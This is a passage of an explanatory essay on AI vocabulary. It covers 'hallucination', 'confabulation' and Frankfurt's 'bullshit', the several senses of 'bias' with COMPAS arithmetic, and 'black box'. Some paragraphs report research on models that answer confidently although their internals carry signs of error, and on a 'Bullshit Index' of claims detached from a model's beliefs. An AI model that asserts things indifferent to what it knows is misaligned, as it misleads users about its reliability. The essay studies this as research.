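|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1934 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1928 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The last column adds up to about 1.03, which is the semantic entropy. It would be zero if all ten answers had meant 1931, however they were worded, and about 2.30 if they had given ten different years. A developer can set a threshold above which the system declines to answer, warns the user or looks up the answer. Semantic entropy does not show which year is right, and 1931 may well be correct.

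Without grouping by meaning, ten wordings of "Paris" could look like ten rival answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of task and model and measured how often it rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, averaged 0.790, while ordinary entropy, which doesn't, averaged 0.691. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method treated this as disagreement.

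A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method cannot catch the error. Sebastian Farquhar made this point in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), and added that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. Later work suggests that consistent errors are common. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that had the right knowledge but gave wrong answers with low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) estimates that 9% to 43% of the errors models make despite having the right knowledge come with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

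Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested newer models on seven sets of questions. The share of wrongly answered questions on which all the sampled answers fell into one group ranged from 39% to 99%. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, not much better than chance.

The grouping may explain part of that poor result. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers when their similarity score passed a threshold, so two financial summaries that differed in one figure could easily have been grouped together. A related method that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.75 on those summaries. The test sets were also small, with 200 questions or fewer. Looking at the model's probabilities for individual words helped in many cases where the answers agreed, but missed errors where those probabilities were high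 throughout.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to answer each question several times. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports a version that needs 41% fewer answers on average to reach the same performance.

### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical meaning in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. The remark may be true. Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

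The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. They call speech bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. A language model produces a likely continuation of a text, and they wrote in Scientific American that nothing in this process checks whether the text is true. They conclude that the model is indifferent to truth and that even its true statements are bullshit. They contrast this with Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there. Macbeth's eyesight normally represents the world and has failed once, whereas ChatGPT, on their account, never tries to represent the world.

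They call this "soft" bullshit because it requires no intention to mislead. They tentatively argue that ChatGPT also produces "hard" bullshit, which misleads people about the speaker's agenda, because it gives the impression of having beliefs. Pantsar and Fabry reply that even the soft version attributes an agenda to a program. They say the hard version replaces the question of whether ChatGPT has intentions with whether people can usefully describe it as if it did, or with a guess about its developers' motives.

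Fisher raises a different problem. If indifference only means having no attitude to the truth, then the wind is indifferent too, yet nobody accuses it of bullshitting when it seems to whisper "shhh" through the trees. The wind is not a speaker, and a mindless program may not be one either. Fisher repairs the argument by defining bullshitting without mental terms. A model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not first assessed for truth. On this definition, models can bullshit but don't have to if developers add suitable checks.

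Fisher's evidence that large language models need not bullshit is weak. In October 2023 ChatGPT produced a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November, given the same prompt, it replied that there was no record of such an event. Fisher thought it had perhaps begun to check its answers, but a single changed reply could also come from randomness in how the model chooses words.

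### Are language models indifferent to truth?

The success of semantic entropy on some models counts against the strongest form of the premise. If a model's answers vary more when they are wrong, its probabilities contain information about its reliability. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

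Researchers disagree about how much more a model's internal activity reveals. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this activity can contain signs of whether an answer is correct, even when the answer is overconfident. Kim and colleagues found that, among methods that look for uncertainty, those that read internal activity were best at detecting persistent errors. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether what it learned is true. If so, a well-learned myth could look much like a well-learned fact. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers its title question "mostly not".

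*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that models' own reports of confidence did not reliably separate right answers from hallucinated ones across model families. For one DeepSeek model on a low setting, average reported confidence was nearly the same for both.

So some information inside a language model does bear on whether its answers are true, and it is plausible that a model often has this information but answers as if it did not. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, permission to say "I don't know" turned most of the persistent errors into admissions of uncertainty. A person who ignored such information until given permission to use it would seem to show Frankfurt's indifference to truth, but in a model this is a tendency that a sentence in the instructions can change. It also fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that grading rewards guessing.

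Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a skilled bullshitter often gets things right and still doesn't care. That is fair, but the dispute is then about how a model uses the information it has, which researchers can measure. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) does so with a "Bullshit Index", which measures how far a model's claims are independent of its internal beliefs. A score near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. Because the index treats indifference as a matter of degree, developers can compare a model before and after a round of training, which the claim that "ChatGPT is bullshit" does not allow.

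### Plain words, and a distinction from Wittgenstein

Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *AI lost the prompt!*, distinguish errors from irregularities, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. An error is a mistake that other people can make sense of. An irregularity violates a certainty on which meaningful talk depends, so users find it incomprehensible. A chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for a library has made an error. If it wrote that the library closes on Mondays because Mondays have not happened yet, that would be an irregularity.

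This distinction describes how readers respond to an output, not how the machine produces it. It might help a designer predict when users will lose trust or stop understanding, but the same process could produce both kinds of output. Irregularities may even be less dangerous, since a reader is more likely to notice the claim about Mondays than a wrong hour.

"Fabrication" was popular with the researchers in the 2024 audit, and it avoids clinical vocabulary. But in ordinary English it suggests making something up on purpose. It fits an invented court case better than a repeated myth, which the model did not invent. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats "fabrication" as another name for confabulation in the narrow sense. "Error" implies the least about the cause, so it doesn't help in choosing a remedy.

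New technical terms also use mental metaphors. Kim and colleagues use "semantic illusion", a term from research on human language, for errors that rewording can fix. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's ark. That is a trick question, but the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions need not involve one.

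### The objection from psychiatry

Some doctors object to "hallucination" on behalf of patients. Østergaard and Nielbo, in a 2023 article that Pantsar and Fabry discuss, called the metaphor imprecise and "highly stigmatizing". These critics worry that people who hear the word daily as a name for a machine's falsehoods will think worse of people who hallucinate, including people with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease and some who are recently bereaved. This concern does not depend on how well the word describes chatbots, and only a study of attitudes to patients could test it.

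Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist, recommended "confabulation" in a 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, partly to avoid this stigma. Teva Brender, the doctor whose article had prompted the letter, agreed that people should give up "hallucination" but replied that "confabulation" also makes software sound alive. Confabulation is a symptom too, so the word could stigmatize people with dementia or brain damage. A word from outside medicine would carry less risk of stigma.

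The medical meaning of "hallucination" can also cause confusion when a patient uses a chatbot. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail took a loaded crossbow to Windsor Castle after a Replika chatbot had affirmed his belief that he was a trained assassin. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) uses the case to argue that people can hallucinate "with" AI when a chatbot helps sustain their false beliefs. Osler acknowledges that clinicians would mostly call these delusions, since a hallucination is a false perception. If this usage spreads, "AI hallucination" could refer to either a chatbot's false sentence or a user's state of mind, and a user in that state may need medical care.

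### Does any mental metaphor work?

Pantsar and Fabry think none of the three main metaphors works. They reject "hallucination" because specialists define it in different ways, because it requires conscious perception, and because producing language is an action, not perception. "Confabulation" is also defined inconsistently, and it applies only to a creature with a personal past. "Bullshit" requires a speaker with an agenda. Pantsar and Fabry note that writers keep replacing one mental metaphor with another, and they ask what anyone would lose by writing "factually incorrect".

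Their case is strong against people who take these words as explanations, but weaker against people who use them as labels, because "computer virus" would fail some of the same tests. Farquhar and colleagues accept that metaphors need care, but they think "hallucination" spread because it points to something important. Osler suggests that different metaphors may bring out different features, and agrees with the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan that the test is whether a metaphor helps people understand the threats. Similarly, OpenAI kept using "hallucination" in its GPT-4 report, while warning in a footnote that the word could give people a wrong picture of how the model learns.

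Search tools reduced false answers in the studies that Kalai and colleagues cite. This casts doubt on Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument that the word "hallucination" would send people after the wrong remedy. They argued that the word suggests connecting the model to real sources, and wrote that such attempts had failed.

### Which failures each word covers

Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, asks for memorable concepts that target specific types of bad output, in place of blanket moral judgements. The four failures of the library's chatbot show how far the proposed words meet that request:

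| Word | Misreported loan rules | Guessed birthday | Repeated myth | Christmas opening time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confabulation, official sense | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bullshit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fabrication | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| Irregularity | No | No | No | No |
| Confabulation, Farquhar and colleagues | If answers vary | If answers vary | No | If answers vary |
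| Confabulation, Kim and colleagues | Not tested | If no rewording helps | If no rewording helps | Not tested |

"Error" and the official sense of "confabulation" cover the same mixture of failures as "hallucination", and "bullshit" also covers true answers. The two technical senses of "confabulation" distinguish between kinds of failure, because each comes with a test that anyone can run. The tests sort errors by how a model behaves when someone asks again, which is only a clue to the mechanism. For example, answers might vary because the model lacks a fact or because the question is ambiguous.

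These tests would work as well under other names, and the shared name creates a risk. A company whose tool flags questions on which a model's answers vary could truthfully advertise that it "detects confabulations." A hospital that knew the word in its official sense might expect the tool to catch every confident falsehood, including a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

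## Bias: one word for several kinds of deviation

"Confabulation" acquired two nearly opposite technical definitions within two years, and "bias" has been acquiring definitions for far longer. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it to the Old French *biais*, a slant. It entered English through the game of bowls, where the balls are weighted on one side and so roll in a curve. Statisticians, engineers and psychologists later used the word for other kinds of deviation. The standard differs from field to field, so someone who hears that a system is biased still needs to know what it deviates from.

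### Six senses

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for working out an unknown quantity from data. Its bias is the average of the estimates it would give over many samples, minus the true value. An unbiased rule can still be a poor one, because its estimates may scatter far above and below the truth. Statisticians measure the scatter by the variance, the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The average squared distance from the truth combines the two:

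> mean squared error = bias² + variance

The formula holds because each error is the sum of two differences, one between the estimate and the rule's average and one between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum also produces a term containing the product of the two differences, but this term averages to zero because the estimates' deviations above and below their own average cancel.

Suppose a librarian wants to know how long books stay out at a small branch, where the true average is 20 days, but has only a few loan records. The average of those records is an unbiased estimate with a variance of, say, 16. The librarian also knows the average for all branches and could report the midpoint between it and the average of the branch's records.

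| | Branch records only | Midpoint, if all branches average 23 days | Midpoint, if all branches average 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 20 | 21.5 | 25 |
| Bias | 0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Variance | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean squared error | 16 | 6.25 | 29 |

Taking the midpoint halves every swing in the records, which cuts the variance to a quarter. If the wider figure is 23 days, the midpoint has more bias than the branch's records alone but much less total error. If the wider figure is 30 days, the midpoint is worse than the records alone.

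Machine learning engineers accept more bias in exchange for less variance when they stop training early or use a smaller model. Waters and Honenberger note in *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) that this can improve accuracy when training data are scarce or noisy, but that a badly chosen bias adds more error than it removes.

Bias has another technical sense in neural networks, where each of many small units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and then adds a constant, which engineers call the bias. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace this use to ADALINE, a network that Bernard Widrow developed in 1960. For example, a spam filter with a single unit might give a message two points for each link and three for each exclamation mark, add the bias, and flag the message if the total is above zero. With a bias of −6, a message needs more than six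 points to be flagged, while with a bias of zero, one link is enough. Training sets the bias along with the weights, and the word in this sense does not imply a fault.

Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning program to prefer one general rule to another when both fit its data. Suppose a program has seen that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. Doubling fits these examples and predicts that 4 goes with 8. But 2*x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) fits them equally well and predicts 14. A programmer who allows only straight lines rules out the second formula in advance. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning is impossible without such a preference. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, describe a trade-off in which a program with too many rules to choose from will fit accidents in the data, and one with too few will miss real patterns.

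Most people who call an AI system biased mean that it treats some group of people worse, or makes more mistakes about them. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied the word to computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups", in a definition that Ghosh and Wilson quote. The word "unfairly" matters because a bank's program that turns down applicants with very low incomes also treats people differently, and Hellström and colleagues point out that this is much of its purpose. People object when a program turns people down because of their ethnicity, which society regards as unfair.

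Psychologists use "cognitive bias" to mean a regular departure from rational judgement, as defined by logic or probability theory. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely if examples come to mind easily. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, contrasts their emphasis on error with Gerd Gigerenzer's view that such shortcuts often work as well as slower methods.

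Finally, a text or a speaker can lean towards one side of a dispute. A single verb can show the lean, since "the minister claimed" casts more doubt than "the minister stated". People can also disagree about what counts as political slant. Suppose a chatbot checks 100 statements from each of two parties, and 30 of one party's statements and 10 of the other's are false. If it corrects every false statement, it will correct one party three times as often as the other. It is then unbiased by the standard of accuracy but biased by the standard of equal treatment. The same ambiguity affects the US dispute over ideological bias in chatbots.

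This history only partly fits the first step of the distortion claim. Widrow used "bias" for a constant, Mitchell for a preference, and Friedman and Nissenbaum for discrimination. They seem to have adopted the common word separately, much as several researchers seem to have arrived at "hallucination" on their own. The moral sense need not have come from statistics. Hellström and colleagues cite a long-established legal meaning, in which bias is judgement based on preconceived notions instead of an impartial look at the facts. A clearer case of transfer came later, when people extended the fairness sense from classifiers to generative models.

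### A risk score that was both biased and unbiased

COMPAS, a classifier that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions, scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, since similar shares of high-scoring black and white defendants did reoffend. The two sides were judging bias by different conditions, and as Hellström and colleagues put it, COMPAS is biased by some conditions and fair by others.

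Three quantities are enough to show how this can happen:

- The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program flags anyway. ProPublica's complaint was about this rate.
- The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The company's defence relied on it.
- The miss rate, or false-negative rate (FNR), is the share of people who reoffend whom the program fails to flag.

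If *p* is the group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who reoffend, then:

> false-positive rate = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (1 − FNR)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relation to analyse scores of this kind. It can be derived by counting flags. The program correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, or one for every four correct flags at a PPV of 0.8. Multiplying these two quantities gives the wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing the result by 1 − *p*, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

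Now take two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a program that has the same PPV and the same miss rate in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |
| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |

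Among people who would never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Yet a judge can trust a flag equally for either group.

Every way of closing the gap has a drawback. Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 5% allows only 25 wrong flags. If four out of five flags must still be right, the program can correctly flag only 100 of the 500 people who reoffend. If it must still catch 400, then 94% of its flags in group A have to be right, which requires a much more accurate program for that group. Wrongly flagging 160 people in group B would also close the gap, but half of the flags there would then be mistakes, and nobody in group A would be better off.

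The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Otherwise, someone has to choose which measure to equalize. Waters and Honenberger suggest equalizing false-positive or false-negative rates where those errors do serious harm, as in decisions about release before trial, and predictive value where mistakes matter less, as in advertising. On that advice, ProPublica's measure suits COMPAS better than the company's. The advice is reasonable, though a judge acting on the score also needs to know that it means the same thing for everyone.

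The base rates may also be wrong. Courts and police record arrests, not crimes, and heavier policing of one district will produce more recorded offences there. Most fairness measures treat the record as accurate. If the record is skewed, Hellström and colleagues warn, equal error rates show only that a program is no more biased than the record. They propose measuring a system against the world as it should be, which first requires agreement on what that world would look like.

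### Stereotypes in generated text and images

The COMPAS arithmetic doesn't transfer easily to a generative model, because a generated picture of a doctor has no correct answer to compare it with. If a thousand such pictures include hardly any women, the set as a whole may be a failure, even though no single picture of a male doctor is one. Researchers have looked for such patterns in popular image generators, and Sasha Luccioni and colleagues built a public tool that shows how these systems depict different professions.

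The target mix is again a choice. Hellström and colleagues report that women made up only 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, and that Google reportedly changed its image search to show a higher share. If an image generator drew 100 of these executives, people could call it biased whether 5 or 50 were women. With 5, it would match the 2018 figure and reproduce the imbalance. With 50, it would misdescribe those companies, perhaps for a good reason.

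Some generated text can be checked against a source. Ghosh and Wilson quote an example from work on machine translation, "The doctor told the nurse that she had been busy." A human translator would take "she" to be the doctor. A system trained on texts in which most doctors were men might make the doctor male when translating into a language that marks gender. That translation would be unfaithful as well as stereotyped, so it could be counted as a hallucination in one study and as bias in another. But a language model that tends to mention clothing and cooking when it writes about women may produce no false or unfaithful sentences.

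### Language models as judges

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers is better, because human graders are slow and expensive. The model may favour an answer because of its position, such as coming first. Suppose the model compares chatbots X and Y on 100 questions. With X's answers first, it prefers X 65 times. With Y's answers first, it prefers X only 45 times. The average, 55, is a fairer measure of how X compares with Y. If a company published the 65, that figure would partly reflect the order of the answers.

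Position bias involves no group of people, and running every comparison in both orders is a simple remedy. More diverse training texts are a sensible response to stereotypes but would not obviously help here. Ghosh and Wilson left studies of position bias out of their review because it was about human identity. They do quote a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues that separates biases related to a text's content from those unrelated to its meaning, and position bias is of the second kind.

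### Why "remove the bias" is not one instruction

An engineer who receives this instruction could reasonably do any of the following:

| What "bias" refers to | What removing it involves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An estimator's bias | Make the average estimate equal the truth | Total error may rise |
| The constant in a neural network | Set it to zero | The network loses a useful adjustment |
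| Inductive bias | Allow every rule that fits the data | The program cannot generalise |
| Unequal false-positive rates | Equalise them | If base rates differ, PPV or the miss rate has to become unequal, unless prediction is perfect |
| Stereotyped output | Change the mix | Someone must choose the target mix |
| Preference for a position | Compare in both orders | The comparison costs twice as much |

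Reducing one kind of bias can increase another. Hellström and colleagues show that one can equalise a program's error rates across groups by forbidding it to learn any rule that would make them unequal, an approach they call fighting bad bias with good. This reduces unfairness but increases inductive bias, because it restricts the rules the program can learn.

Abstention creates another conflict. A developer might set a loan program to approve an application only when the program's confidence is above some threshold. Hellström and colleagues describe how this can count against groups with few past applicants, because less data usually means less confidence. The same could happen with a chatbot that declines to answer when unsure. It would guess fewer birthdays, but it would also have less to say about people and places that its training text seldom mentions, so a remedy for hallucination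 could produce bias.

Even the fairness sense of "bias" covers several mechanisms. Johnson imagines three evaluators who reject Mary's application to study mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thinking. The second sincerely believes in equality but somehow finds Mary less suitable. The third is a program trained on the records of past students who went on to successful careers. An argument might change the first evaluator's mind, but it would do nothing to the program. Johnson concludes that fighting one instance of a bias can easily leave another intact. By the test of remedies, this supports the second step of the distortion claim.

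In one common case, though, several senses of "bias" call for the same remedy. Hellström and colleagues mention a passport machine in New Zealand that rejected an Asian man's photograph because it classified his eyes as closed. Its training set may have had too few pictures of Asian men. A statistician would call that a biased sample, and the man could fairly call the machine biased. Training on more representative pictures could address both complaints. Here "bias" names both a cause and its effect, and a reader who confused the two meanings would still ask for the right remedy.

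### How researchers use the word

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, searched databases and conference proceedings for "bias" and narrowed 16,464 results to 6,520 papers on AI published after 2000. They applied topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the abstracts and got 39 topics. Fifteen were unstable when they repeated the analysis, and human coders rejected six more as incoherent or irrelevant.

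For each of the 18 remaining topics, the coders read the most typical papers and wrote down what "bias" meant. In work on fairness it meant discrimination based on attributes such as race or gender, and in research on predictive models it meant systematic error. In computer vision it could be a helpful feature, as when programmers copy people's tendency to look at the centre of a scene. In work on search algorithms it was a deliberate preference for promising solutions. Cybersecurity researchers used the word both for a setting to adjust and for skewed data. Jarrahi and colleagues group these uses under two broad conceptions, a technical one that treats bias as a divergence from accuracy and a sociotechnical one that treats it as unfair outcomes arising from technology and society together.

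The review is good evidence that the word has many uses in the field, but weaker evidence that these uses cause confusion. Topic modelling groups papers by vocabulary, so 18 topics need not be 18 meanings. One topic is the "bias field", a smooth distortion in magnetic resonance images, which radiologists are unlikely to confuse with prejudice. The two coders agreed on whether a topic was relevant to bias only 75% of the time. The division into two conceptions is also loose. Jarrahi and colleagues place data bias on the sociotechnical side, but that theme includes the preferences of search algorithms and a technical problem in training image networks. Their claim that the variety makes it hard for researchers to talk across topics is plausible, but they did not observe any such conversations.

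Ghosh and Wilson looked more closely at a narrower set of 189 papers on AI systems and human identity, from four leading venues over ten years. They found that 155 papers, or 82%, had no working definition of "bias". Of those, 61 gave examples instead of a definition, but the other 94 defined bias by a mathematical measure. So about half of all the papers specified precisely what they were measuring, and a formula is often clearer than a sentence. Ghosh and Wilson's objection is still reasonable, since a formula can measure how far a set of images is from an even split between men and women without explaining who suffers from the difference.

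They also found that 151 papers studied gender, and that 138 of these treated it as binary. Authors often explained that labelled data were easy to get. If a paper reports that a method "reduces bias" after testing it on men and women, a reader could wrongly infer that it also reduces bias by caste or disability. The breadth of the word would cause this mistake even if everyone agreed on its definition.

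In 2020, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues asked language researchers to define "bias", and Ghosh and Wilson conclude that the researchers have not done so. Their figures for this trend are unclear, since one passage gives 94 of the 155 papers that leave the term undefined as coming from the last five years, and another gives 74 of 136. Neither figure shows whether practice has improved without the total number of papers from each period. Ghosh and Wilson also took only the first 250 search results from each of two of the venues.

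### Do the senses share a core?

The single word might be an advantage if all these uses had something in common. Johnson thinks they share a function. Evidence often leaves several conclusions open, and a bias leads a person or system to one of them. For example, people see shaded circles on a page as bumps or hollows because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption, Mitchell's inductive bias and a stereotype about Mary all fill a gap in the evidence, but this shared function doesn't determine whether they do harm.

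The philosopher Thomas Kelly holds instead, in *Bias* (2022), that objectionable biases are systematic departures from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. To include harmless cases such as a biased coin, he adds the idea of symmetry, the expectation that one should treat like cases alike. Philosophers disagree about whether harmless cases count as bias. Antony (2022) regards the neutral meaning, a bent or tendency, as fundamental, as in a slightly bent coin that lands more often on one side. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against recognising a non-pejorative sense at all. Kelly defends that sense in *In Defense of Bias*, where he also rejects Johnson's account because many typical biases do not involve gaps in the evidence.

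*Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, offers a counterexample to his main definition. A basketball referee always calls a foul on the attacker when the defender is at fault, and does so equally for both teams. The referee departs systematically from the rules but seems incompetent, not biased. Symmetry is more helpful here than the reviewer's verdict suggests, because the referee treats the two teams alike but attackers and defenders differently. A person could therefore call the referee unbiased between teams and biased between roles.

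Waters and Honenberger apply this idea to AI and define bias as the "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". The definition fits most of the senses above. A learning program favors some rules over others that fit the data equally well, a judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places, and people in one group face a higher risk of a false alarm than people in another. The constant in a neural network fits the definition less well. On their account, an asymmetry is bad for one of three reasons: it makes a representation less accurate, it is unfair, or it breaks a valid rule of reasoning. They therefore advise anyone who reports a bias to say which symmetry the system violates and whether the violation is undesirable.

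The advice is good, but it would work equally well for someone who thought the senses had nothing in common. Consider this inference:

> Every system that learns from data must have a bias. Therefore nobody can blame a hiring program for rejecting more women than equally qualified men.

The argument's premise is about inductive bias, but its conclusion is about discrimination. Someone who had learned only that all biases are asymmetries might find the inference more convincing, because both would seem to be examples of one thing. Waters and Honenberger would distinguish the two cases and reject the inference, since a system needs some asymmetries but not discriminatory ones. Knowing what all biases have in common helps a speaker see what question to ask, but avoiding the mistake depends on answering it.

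ProPublica and the company behind COMPAS both demanded equal treatment of like cases, so symmetry cannot settle their dispute. ProPublica compared people who did not reoffend, while the company compared people with the same scores. Choosing which comparison matters more is a moral question about errors and punishment that a definition of "bias" cannot answer.

A public argument in 2020 shows how much a definition of bias might help. A program that sharpened blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama's face into a white man's. It did a similar job to Baker and Kanade's algorithm, so its invented pixels were "hallucinated" in the older sense of that word, but the public complaint was about bias. The AI researcher Yann LeCun explained that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and hundreds of people joined the dispute. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (Zajko, 2020) reports that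 several participants noted that people were starting from very different implicit ideas of bias. The third step of the distortion claim predicts this kind of trouble.

But LeCun's critics also objected that his explanation stopped at the data and ignored scholarship on the people and institutions behind it. Zajko, a sociologist, considers this the larger problem and would prefer researchers to talk about inequality, since reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression. If everyone had agreed beforehand to use "bias" only for skewed data, the critics would have needed another word, but they would still have disagreed with LeCun about how much of the problem AI researchers are responsible for.

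## Black box: secrecy, complexity and limited access

Critics of COMPAS, a risk score that courts use, accuse it of bias and also call it a black box because the company behind it keeps the formula secret. People call ChatGPT a black box too, although its developers can look up every number inside it. Publishing the COMPAS formula would resolve the complaint about secrecy, but publishing ChatGPT's numbers would do little for most people who call it a black box.

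### From a method to a complaint

In engineering, a black box was a problem to solve rather than a fault. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby discussed the idea at length in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on the science of control and communication in machines and living things. He describes how an engineer can study an unknown system by feeding in a steady wave of one frequency, recording the output, and repeating the test at other frequencies. The pattern of outputs reveals some of the system's properties. According to *The Black Box*, a commentary on Ashby's chapter about the method, engineers faced the problem literally when a sealed bomb-sight broke and they were not allowed to open it.

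Such tests cannot always show what is inside the box. Two five-ohm resistors joined end to end carry the same current as a single ten-ohm one, so an engineer who measures only the current cannot tell which the box contains. In *Darkening the Black Box*, Glanville (2017) credits the physicist James Clerk Maxwell with the original black box thought experiment, and argues that an observer's account should be judged by whether it works, not whether it is true.

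In this usage, "black box" described the limits of the investigator's knowledge, since the makers of the bomb-sight presumably knew what was in it. In 2015 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale turned the term into an accusation in *The Black Box Society*, a book about companies that score and rank people by secret methods. Pasquale noted that an aircraft's black box is a recorder, so the phrase can also mean a full account of what happened. The first step of the distortion claim fits this history fairly well, because a name for a method became a name for a defect. But the term's association with secrecy is older than its use by critics of AI, since the bomb-sight was off limits too.

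### Five meanings and their remedies

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three kinds of opacity. An owner may keep a system secret. A reader may lack the training to understand its code, as most people do. Or the system may be too complex for anyone to explain in human terms. Burrell's example of the third kind is a spam filter. An engineer can print the weight that the filter gives to each word, but the list does not include a reason such as "this message is trying to get your bank details".

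Software testers still use "black box" much as Ashby did, for a test in which they see only inputs and outputs. Other people call a system a black box when they cannot predict what it will do.

The remedy for secrecy is disclosure to the public or to an inspector. Readers without training need teaching or an adviser. The remedy for complexity is a simpler system or research into how the complex one works. Testers with limited access need the system's internals and the records of its use. If behaviour is hard to predict, the remedies are wider testing and tighter limits on what the system may do.

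Limited access is different from secrecy, though it can look like it. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement may see everything while the public sees nothing. A developer with full access may also choose to test a model from the outside. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) uses the term "black-box methods" for reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, even though Lindsey works for Anthropic, the company that built the models.

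A simple process can also be unpredictable. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. This takes 10 steps from 26 and 111 from 27. The rule is easy to understand, but few people would guess the difference without doing the sums.

### Four systems compared

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants two points for a steady job and one for five years at the same address, takes away three for a missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least two points. The bank keeps this scorecard secret. A rejected applicant cannot tell why they were turned down, but the bank could explain the decision completely in one paragraph.

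A consumer group could also discover the bank's policy from outside if it could run made-up applications through the system. With three yes-or-no answers, there are only eight possible applications. After trying them all, the group would conclude that the bank lends to people with a steady job and no missed payment. It could then predict every decision, but it would not know that the card also gives a point for the address, because that point never changes a decision.

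Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) includes a scorecard, built by a machine learning algorithm, that estimates how likely someone leaving prison is to be arrested within three years. A person gets a point for two or more earlier arrests and a point for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or over. Two more items cover longer records and arrests under local ordinances. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, a risk of 26.9%. A defendant can check the sum and dispute whether age should count.

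Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, the roughly 32 billion numbers that training produced, but the model is still not easy to understand. Most users of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, can only send it text and read the reply. Its developer has the weights, but they do not by themselves explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic wrote in *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023) that its researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it led to the behaviour they saw.

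| | Undisclosed scorecard | Published scorecard | Open-weight language model | Closed language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner keep it secret? | Yes | No | Not the weights, but often the training text | Yes |
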